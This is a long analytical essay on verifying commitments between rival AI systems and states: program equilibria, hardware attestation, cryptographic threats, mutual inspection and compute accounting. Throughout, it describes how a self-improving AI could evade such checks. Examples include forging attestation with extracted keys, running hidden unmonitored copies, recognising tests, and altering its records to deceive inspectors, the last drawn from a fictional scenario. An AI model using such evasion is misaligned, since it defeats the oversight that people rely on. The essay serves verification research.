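Two programs that always go fast are still an equilibrium, even when mutual restraint is stable too. No program can get more than 0.48 against an always-fast rival, and another always-fast program gets exactly that. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism they tested, including mediators and contracts, and Glass finds the same for strategies written in prose.

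Glass argues that players who can't tell what the others will submit would still avoid the always-fast program. In the table of four programs, PrudentBot never does worse than the always-fast program, and does better against FairBot and other PrudentBots. A system certain that its rival will race loses nothing by racing too, but one that sees even a small chance of facing FairBot or PrudentBot should prefer PrudentBot. The argument depends on which programs a system thinks possible, since someone could write one that rewards going fast.

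It also assumes that being readable doesn't lower a system's payoff. If opening its program to inspection lowers a system's payoff by 0.02, PrudentBot is worth submitting only when the chance of meeting a conditionally careful rival exceeds about 17%, because meeting such a rival raises the payoff by 0.12. A system that expects a race would keep its program secret and go fast, and its rival might do the same for the same reason.

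The wording of the condition matters as much as the players' expectations. If two programs are each careful unless they can prove that the other will go fast, both will race. A proof that both will race would lead them to do so, and by Löb's theorem this means that such a proof exists. FairBot sounds less trusting, because it goes fast unless it can prove that its rival will be careful, but Barasz and colleagues note that this need for proof is why two FairBots cooperate. Oesterheld's program also depends on its default. If it went fast 5% of the time without checking what its rival would do, two copies would always race.

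A language model that reads both programs might break the tie differently. When the winning strategy in Glass's tournament meets a copy of itself, it is consistent with both sides sharing and with neither sharing. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge, not the strategy. Rival AI systems would have no common judge unless they agreed on one, and two judges with different tendencies might reach different answers.

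Those inclinations vary widely. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A system that chose restraint because its rival's previous version was cooperative could easily be wrong about the next version.

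## Checking that a rival runs the program it has shown

A system could show its rival a program that improves itself only carefully, then run a different one. FairBot can prove things about the code it reads, but it can't prove that the other system is running that code. Even if the system runs the program it showed, the rival may not understand it well enough to predict what it will do. And even a program that the rival understands gives little assurance if its owner is running a second copy elsewhere that improves itself at full speed.

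A system relying on a rival's promise has to find out which program the rival is running, what that program will do, and whether anything outside the program undoes the promise. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) write that program games are hard to use in practice partly because it is hard to show that shared code really governs behaviour. Attestation, which is evidence that a given machine is running a given program, partly overcomes this difficulty.

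### Attestation step by step

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's other software, even its operating system, can't read or alter. Intel, AMD and Arm have versions of this, and Nvidia offers similar protection on its AI chips. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which the protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%.

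Suppose system A wants to prove to system B that it is running the gatekeeper, the short program they wrote together to decide which updates each may adopt.

1. B computes a hash of the gatekeeper. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. B has to trust that A can't make two different programs with the same hash. By brute force, that would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.
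2. A's processor loads the gatekeeper into the protected area and computes the hash of what it has loaded. B has to trust the chip's design and built-in software. B also has to check that the gatekeeper can't load more code later, because the hash covers only what was there at the start.
3. B sends a random number. The processor puts the number and the hash into a short report and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording of an earlier one. B has to trust that nobody has extracted the key, and that nobody can forge a signature without it.
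4. B checks the signature against a certificate, in which the chip's manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip. B has to trust the manufacturer, along with anyone who could put pressure on it or steal its own signing key.
5. B compares the hash in the report with the one it computed. If they match, A's chip was running the gatekeeper when the random number arrived.

A could also attest to its whole neural network, since a hash identifies a model without revealing its parameters. But that hash would change with every permitted improvement, while the gatekeeper's hash stays the same.

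Attestation has known weaknesses. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract secrets from protected areas by timing the processor's cache, observing which parts of memory a program uses, or exploiting instructions that the processor runs in advance in case it needs them. In a self-improvement race, the party with the most to gain from such an attack owns the machine and can take it apart.

A TPM is a common security chip that can store the private key proving a device's identity. Garrett (2026), a security developer, guesses in *What do we do with keys?* that extracting such a key costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. The chips that run AI may be harder to open, but a system competing for a decisive lead could spend far more. With one extracted key, the system could sign false reports about which program it was running. Keeping the machines at a guarded site that neither rival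 controls would help, but that requires physical inspection of data centres as well as cryptography.

Imperfect evidence can be enough. In the numerical game with q at 0.8, a system that is careful when it sees a valid report gains 0.12 over racing if the report is genuine, and loses 0.236 if it is a forgery. Relying on the report is worthwhile if the chance of forgery is below about 34%. But B may have no good way to estimate that chance, while A knows whether it has the key.

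### How AI has affected the cryptography

A signature is secure only while nobody can quickly solve a certain mathematical problem, and AI systems have become very good at mathematics. Two sets of discoveries made public within a few days of each other in late 2026 affect attestation differently.

Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematical objects behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, two American standards designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA is for signatures, and ML-KEM is for agreeing on secret keys. The main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the regular patterns in structured lattices, which both standards use for efficiency. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, examined the work before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack breaks neither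 standard. Even against their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, making it much less efficient than earlier attacks, which were already impractical.

The result concerns how the computation needed for an attack grows with the degree, which is the size of a lattice's structured parts. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm has an advantage only at extremely large degrees, while the standards use small, fixed ones. More secure versions of ML-DSA use more parts of degree 256 rather than larger parts.

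Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The American standards agency NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

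The other discoveries are more worrying for attestation because they concern cryptography already in use. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed them, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery unrelated to Anthropic's lattice work, but declined to say which algorithms it affected (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

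The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda tried to work out the answer from advice the National Security Agency (NSA) published at the same time. The NSA told operators to look for several algorithms, including all the common 256-bit elliptic curves, but still accepted RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA doesn't say so in the advice.

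| Signature method | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256 | Probably weakened, by Valsorda's inference; no official confirmation |
| RSA-2048 | The NSA tolerates it where old systems need it |
| RSA-3072 and the larger curve P-384 | Acceptable to the NSA as a stopgap |
| ML-DSA | No practical attack, but lower long-term confidence |

If Valsorda is right, much existing hardware may need replacing. A website can switch to a new method with a software update, but a chip may not be able to. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048, according to Garrett, and RSA is much slower at signing. Someone who could forge the manufacturer's certificates could also pass off a fake chip as genuine. The hash in step 1 looks safer, because the NSA's list covers methods for signing and exchanging keys, not hash functions.

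In this case, the companies told the government what they had found. A system that planned to cheat would keep such a discovery secret and use it to forge reports, and its rival might never know. CIRG recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics. If each report carried both an RSA and an ML-DSA signature, a forger would have to break both. This protects well against a single lucky discovery, but less well against a system that is much better at mathematics than everyone else.

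The parties check signatures live during an inspection, so if someone learns to forge them in five years, that does no harm today. Secrets that the parties exchange during the inspection are more vulnerable, because an adversary can store the encrypted data now and decrypt it later. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

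### Three ways to understand a rival

A person could read the gatekeeper in an afternoon, but a rival would also want to know whether the large network behind the gatekeeper will try to bypass it. Leskelä describes several ways AI systems might come to understand one another well enough to trust a promise, and three of them are relevant here.

One approach is for the systems to have designs that others can read. Some researchers argue that this needn't make the systems much less capable, because many different models can do a given task about equally well, and a few are likely to be readable. Leskelä doubts that the argument extends to general intelligence, especially under competition. If a readable design improves even slightly more slowly, a system that adopts it alone falls behind, so the rivals would have to include readability in the agreement.

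A system could also be built from modules that an inspector examines one at a time. But the modules have to work together, and Leskelä warns that a system could use trustworthy modules in underhanded ways. For example, a module that finds flaws in software is as useful for getting around the system's own gatekeeper as for defending it.

If the systems still cannot read each other, they could jointly build an arbitrator, a far more capable system that judges whether each of them intends to keep its promises. It would only verify promises, not punish anyone, so systems with very different values might accept it. Because all of them would help build it, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. Developers could also set up an arbitrator in advance, or a system that the others already trusted could act as one.

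An arbitrator has to stay much more capable than the systems it judges, so it must grow as they do. This would take a lot of resources, which the systems would have to supply from what they gain by cooperating. Leskelä isn't sure that the gains would be enough, but suggests that the systems might no longer need an arbitrator once the most valuable agreements were in place.

The arbitrator creates another problem for an agreement about self-improvement. It would be the most capable system in existence, so its builders would have to improve it beyond the point where the parties had stopped, which risks value drift. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce a deal between them, and even they aren't entirely sure it has the goals they intended. Slow, careful improvement by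 the parties would at least make it easier for an arbitrator to stay ahead.

The easiest option is to use trust that already exists. Suppose A and B can understand each other because they share many modules, and B and C trust each other because of their shared history. A and C have nothing in common, but they can verify an agreement through B. Leskelä imagines larger networks in which systems pay one another to check promises. In models from cooperative game theory, members who connect others receive a larger share of the gains, so B would have a reason to take part.

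But trust weakens along a chain. If each link is 90% reliable and failures are independent, a chain of three links is 73% reliable and a chain of four is 66%. In the numerical game, a system needs to be just over 66% sure of its rival for conditional restraint to be worthwhile, so four links are slightly too many. If there are only a few contenders, B is also likely to be one of them, and might falsely vouch for C if a race between A and C would help B.

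### Can anyone read a large neural network?

An arbitrator or intermediary would still have to judge large neural networks, if future systems resemble present ones. Leskelä compares this to reading animal brains. No person could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, let alone what it will want in an hour. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet researchers who have mapped the connections between them still can't fully explain its behavior. Even a far more intelligent observer may therefore be unable to understand another mind by inspecting it.

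The comparison is probably too pessimistic for AI. The worm's wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each affects the next. An inspector with a copy of a rival's network has the exact strength of every connection. It can also run the network as often as it likes, change one part and observe the effect. To hide something from the inspector, a system has to remove every trace of it. Leskelä also expects attempts at deception to leave some traces, and thinks an inspector would draw on a system's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

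But a system that is worse than its inspector overall may still be better in some areas, and one blind spot in the inspection is enough for it to hide something. It may also know the inspector's methods and train itself to defeat them. Predicting what a network will do when a decisive lead is within reach is also harder than explaining its past decisions. Leskelä finds this kind of transparency especially implausible when one party is much more able than the other. Rivals therefore have a reason to agree early, while they are still close enough in ability to inspect each other.

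Systems that can't read each other could still test copies of each other in invented situations, such as a chance to adopt an unchecked improvement while nobody is watching. If a copy behaved well in all 300 situations, the inspector could be about 95% confident that it would cheat in fewer than 1% of similar ones. That may not be good enough, because a self-improving system has many chances to cheat, and one that cheats 1% of the time has a 63% probability of cheating at least once in a hundred chances.

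Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test. Good behaviour when little is at stake is also weak evidence, even outside a test. Leskelä points out that when the stakes rise over time, most systems would prefer to be honest early on, whatever they plan to do later.

### Changes outside the program

Even a complete understanding of a rival's network may not be enough to verify its commitment. Leskelä notes that an inspector who had thoroughly examined a system's internals would still struggle to rule out that it had secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. For example, it could have rented computers under another name, left a copy there to improve without restriction, and then deleted its memory of this, which would make its promise sincere.

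Leskelä considers it impossibly strict for the rivals to require each other to disclose everything relevant, because even tiny differences between what two systems believe could matter, and nobody can predict which.

A simple automatic mechanism doesn't remove the problem either. Leskelä gives the example of Soviet nuclear control systems that could presumably launch a retaliatory strike in response to sensor readings, with minimal human involvement. Such a mechanism is easy to understand, but its owner can still control the mechanism's surroundings so that it never triggers. Similarly, the gatekeeper could block every forbidden update on its own machine while a copy of the system improved on another machine that had no gatekeeper. Attestation produces evidence only about machines that take part in it, so the rivals would also have to find the machines that don't.

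### Inspecting without giving away secrets

DiGiovanni and Clifton use an example from international relations to show how fear of exposing secrets can destroy an agreement both sides would prefer.

Two countries are close to war over some territory. One has a strong army, but the other doesn't know this and offers too little to settle. The strong country could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover its weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. If a surprise attack on the right place gains the attacker 1 and one on the wrong place loses it 2, an attack without an inspection is worth −0.5 on average, so nobody tries one. After an inspection, an attack is worth 1. The strong country therefore refuses to be inspected, and the two go to war.

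DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side hands its decisions to a program that examines the other side's program before revealing anything. The program reveals its side's secrets only if the other program will reveal its own and then do what they agreed, which here includes leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, it keeps the secrets and punishes the other side. The secrets therefore reach only a party that has already committed not to exploit them. When players can disclose conditionally in this way, a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's holds even if they have private information.

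Each program might wait for the other to go first. To prevent this, each has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, as in Oesterheld's simulation-based program. A shared source of random numbers ensures that all the programs do so at the same time. A cheat can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game from this, or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 0.01.

A rival that reads a system's code can also read any private information stored in it. To prevent this, the system could keep its strategy in a separate module and show only that. Alternatively, both systems could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what each system's program permits, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge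 that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and ability to commit that their scheme assumes.

Schlegel and Sun concentrate on making the inspector forget. They start from the economist Kenneth Arrow's paradox, in which a buyer wants to examine information before paying for it but has no need to pay after seeing it. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves proof that it has done so. Two hostile countries could each send a general to tour the other's bases, including the secret weapons. The generals would negotiate a settlement based on who would win a war, then take the pill so that neither could use what they had seen to plan an attack.

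An AI inspector could do something similar without a pill by running in a trusted execution environment, examining the rival's system, sending out a verdict in an agreed form and deleting everything else. Attestation would let both sides confirm in advance that the inspector's program does exactly this. Without protected hardware, the rival would have little reason to trust a promise to forget, because the inspector could keep a hidden copy of what it had learned.

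For self-improvement, the inspector could run the agreed check for value drift and report only "pass" or "fail". The rival wouldn't learn how the system had improved or exactly how capable it was. The questions would have to be fixed beforehand, because each yes-or-no answer can carry one bit of information, and a rival that could ask anything would learn a lot from a few hundred inspections.

Because the inspector deletes its evidence, a party that fails the inspection can blame a fault in the inspector, and nobody can show otherwise. A second inspection might settle the dispute, but only if that party hasn't changed its system in the meantime. The parties could keep a sealed copy of each system they inspect, but somebody would then have to keep those copies secret.

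### A fictional example of mutual evaluation

The AI Futures Project's scenario describes in detail how two AIs inspect each other, though it is fiction and not evidence of what would happen. In October 2027, the American president orders two companies to have their most advanced systems, Elara-3 and Agent-4, test each other for hidden goals. Only Agent-4 has such goals.

The conditions are better than most real inspectors could expect. Both companies hand over their systems' complete memories and records of everything the systems have produced. The Department of Energy runs several copies of each system, isolated from the copies at their companies to prevent collusion. Over a week, the systems carry out hundreds of tests, including some that no human team could have designed alone. They decode each other's memories, set each other real tasks and look inside each other's networks for signs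 of deception.

Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 altered its records before the tests began, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious actions. The human scientists judging the results find them ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway, on the grounds that it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", but by then Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself.

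Some of this is preventable. Agent-4 would have found it much harder to change its records later if protected hardware had signed them as they were produced. The stolen copy is a harder problem, because examining the system in the laboratory could not stop a copy from running somewhere else. The scientists were uncertain because they had to choose between two accusers who were both more capable than they were. If Elara-3 had been deciding for itself whether to make an agreement with Agent-4, its own findings would have been enough reason to refuse.

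## Monitoring the computing power used for improvement

Attestation shows what a particular machine is running, but it can't show that the owner has no other machines, and the rival may be unable to understand the program. Arms control has dealt with similar problems by monitoring the inputs to a weapon rather than its owner's intentions. For AI, the obvious input is compute. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from a handful of companies. A party that can't determine the goals of its rival's system might still be able to count the rival's chips and work out how much improvement they could support.

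### What nuclear inspectors measure

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a detector. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to show that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. AI has no equivalent measurement, and attempts to interpret the inner workings of neural networks haven't yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

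A warhead emits neutrons continuously, so an inspector can measure them on any visit. But once a chip's owner has overwritten its memory, an inspector cannot tell from the chip whether it spent last month training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The model itself is a file that the owner can copy elsewhere. Computing does leave traces while it happens, in the power a chip draws and the data it exchanges with other chips, but someone has to measure them at the time.

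In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. They therefore expected verification to require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both the people and the computers throughout every participating country.

They also thought that a state would gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than on a nuclear one. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs between 1945 and 1964, and states that were years behind the leader could still build a deterrent. If AI systems greatly speed up the design of their successors, a lead of a few months could amount to many generations of technology. Other countries can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty afterwards, but a state that had secretly gone through an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand the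 punishment.

The same danger gives states more to gain from an agreement. One more nuclear power is a limited threat to countries that already have a deterrent, whereas a race to build powerful AI threatens everyone, through an accident or through the winner's dominance. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that controlling AI would be both more valuable and harder than controlling nuclear weapons. They suggested that early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage, which they could then use to enforce caution. That would do little to help rivals who want an agreement between equals.

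Chips are now a much better thing to monitor than "computers" were in 2011. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

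### Finding and gathering the chips

Inspectors would have to stop the misuse of chips they already watch, bring new chips under watch as they leave the factory, and find existing chips that someone has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are manageable because each has a reliable last resort: inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building, and the few chip factories can stop production. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as a breach requires less compute.

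Public records of who owns advanced AI chips and where they are have large gaps. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. It has also identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may already know where many of those are.

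How easily a site can be found depends mostly on how it gets rid of heat. The usual measure of size is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | High, even if the owner tries to hide it |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Good, unless the owner tries to hide it |
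| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Uncertain |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Very low from outside |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. They caution that the 10,000-chip figure is based on this one analysis, and that agencies with secret methods might find smaller sites.

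*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes concentrating on tracking chips, because the buildings that house them are hard to find. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Future chips might be roughly located by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, though anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its responses.

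The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. No one could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

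The notes to a similar draft on the website If Anyone Builds It describe how the chips could be gathered. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, monitored by inspectors. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could start with the largest sites, with those of more than 100,000 chips declared in the first ten days and those of more than 10,000 in the next thirty. Working in stages would keep the load manageable for inspectors, but it would also give cheats more time to hide smaller clusters.

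### Accounting for the work

After locating the chips, inspectors need to find out how they were used. In compute accounting, an operator records every job, proves that the records are true, and shows that the unrecorded chip-hours are too few for a breach.

An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Running at 40% of that speed, it does about 10²¹ FLOP in a 30-day month, so a party with 100,000 such chips can do about 10²⁶ FLOP a month. If inspectors can verify 96% of that, the unverified 4% comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a single training run. To keep the unverified part below that limit, inspectors would have to verify at least 99% of the computation. The required share rises with the number of chips, reaching 99.9% for a million.

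Inspectors can't repeat every job, but they can repeat a random sample. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, describes a way to do this between hostile states:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between the operator's machines.
2. The inspector receives only a hash of each record, so the operator keeps the data but can't alter it unnoticed.
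3. The inspector picks records at random after the work has finished.
4. The operator enters those records into a sealed facility, where computers supplied by each side repeat the work separately.
5. The facility compares the results and releases only an answer in a form agreed beforehand.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar check for customers of commercial AI services. Hashes have to match exactly, to show that nobody has altered the data. The recalculated numbers only have to fall within a small tolerance, because calculations repeated on different hardware rarely match to the last digit. The method divides the work into blocks that inspectors can check separately and in parallel.

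The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of records. If an operator falsifies one record in a thousand, 3,000 random samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one false record, whether there are a million records or a billion. Cankaya argues that an operator that cheats in secret is much easier to stop than an open attacker, because a single failure exposes it. The operator is deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain.

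A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, since a software error or a cosmic ray could also cause one. Sampling won't deter cheating if operators can dismiss every mismatch as a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a breach. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the normal error rate first and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either fault or malice. The paper leaves open what those steps should be.

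Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work produced the declared result. The same chips might also have done other work. A power meter can indicate that chips were busy, but, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes, it can't confirm that the declared work kept them busy. Inspectors need both checks, along with a good estimate of how much computing each job should take. Otherwise, an operator could overstate how much computing its permitted work needs and use the difference for something else.

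Scher and Thiergart suggest making the leftover chip-hours less useful. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones between groups. Each group could still send text to users, but groups couldn't exchange the much larger amounts of data that joint training requires. At the speed assumed above, a group working alone would do about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, well below the 10²⁴ limit.

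### Evidence from people

Hardware checks can't cover hardware that inspectors don't know about, so every serious plan also relies on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three can expose secret data centres and false entries in the accounts, and they need no new technology.

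Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would restrict, few enough for governments to keep track of. How well tracking them works depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal they are, and a data centre with 100 chips needs very few people.

### Three reports on what is feasible

Much of the planning for such a system comes from three long reports that appeared in mid-2025, although Scher and Thiergart's carries an earlier date. Another is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. All three assume that governments will try hard to cheat.

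| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale they consider** | Possibly data centres with a few thousand chips, since several could train together | Thousands of chips used for several months | Small data centres too, since they assume that training across sites loses little efficiency |
| **Main mechanisms** | Chip tracking, inspections, re-running work, limits on connections between chips | Security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, three layers based on people | Purpose-built monitoring devices and a data centre that both sides have verified |
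| **Ready now** | Physical inspections; most other methods aren't | Whistleblowing and interviews; a cheat could probably get round the hardware layers | Agreements to pool resources, but not rules on what data centres compute |
| **Time needed** | Years for most methods; under two for one type of add-on device | No date; depends on solving a list of research problems | A few years of serious effort |

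The reports differ mainly in how much their proposals require of the hardware. Baker and colleagues exclude small operations, partly to protect ordinary users from surveillance. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms will improve rapidly and that treaties will cover even secret military uses. They still judge that rules on data centres could be verifiable within five years, but they are much less hopeful about rules on AI in weapons.

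Scher and Thiergart are the most willing to rely on on-site inspectors where the technology to verify what a chip is doing is missing. This makes an early agreement possible in principle, but the difficulty becomes political rather than technical, because each side would have to let the other's inspectors into its most sensitive buildings.

The reports' agreement that verification is feasible is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, who each co-wrote one of the other reports, also co-wrote the Oxford one. The few years they estimate would also begin only once serious work does. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* quote a 2024 estimate of two to five years for secure monitoring features in chips, and add that more than a year later the wait was still about as long.

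### Tests and prototypes in 2026

Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could recognise forbidden training from a chip's power use if a capable state was trying to disguise it, but thought the method might work if inspectors first recorded the power use of permitted work. Kimpson (2026) tested that idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* by clamping a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recording 23.4 hours of current.

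The detector learned only from permitted activity (answering queries and sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. Kimpson also summarises two earlier tests in 2026, which used detectors that had learned from labelled examples of training. Those detectors were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but less reliable against some disguises they hadn't seen.

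Kimpson's method needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, which inspectors must make on the operator's own machine. The test also used a small model, and the operator didn't adapt to the detector as a real cheat would.

False alarms could be a problem at scale. The detector raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since training a large model would trigger alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has yet shown how well this works across a whole data centre.

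Work on the other parts of the system is at a similar stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record everything entering and leaving a cluster. The gateway would split the light in the optical fibres so that each side could process its own copy of the signal without trusting the other's chips. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

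*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects that already have hardware. Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of H200s and re-runs the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted out racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This should be more informative than a test in which a system's designers choose the attacks.

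These projects cover single racks, while the parties to an agreement would own hundreds of thousands of chips or more. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government and industry jointly build testbeds and then one fully verifiable data centre. In November, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers examined three approaches to verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries could settle on any of them.

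The US and Chinese governments haven't agreed on limits to compute. Their latest understanding is that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### How quickly a hidden site could break the limit

Suppose that a party hides 10,000 chips, each with the speed and 40% use assumed earlier, and trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP:

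10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on the size of a training run. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². A proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the ban at 10²⁵, and two others, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, set it at 10²⁷. The time needed to reach each limit depends on the number of chips:

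| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times could be shorter. The notes on If Anyone Builds It assume that chips calculate with less precise numbers, which doubles their maximum speed, and run at 50% of that maximum. The chips would then work 2.5 times faster, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than 12 days. Sixteen chips, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins, but only a week to reach 10²², where approval is required. A cheat who spread the chips over many small sites would lose some speed, though Harack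 and colleagues assume that the loss would be slight.

Suppose that inspectors, agencies and informants together need 30 days to find a new site. To catch a breach in time at the original speed, they would have to find sites of just under 1,000 chips for a limit of 10²⁴, just under 10,000 for 10²⁵, and nearly a million for 10²⁷. Satellites and power records work well for sites of nearly a million chips, barely work for those near 10,000, and are unreliable for those near 1,000. The strictest limit offers the most protection against dangerous models but is the hardest to police. Even if the search took only a week, a site would need about 4,000 chips to reach 10²⁴ before anyone found it, which is still below the size that satellites reliably detect.

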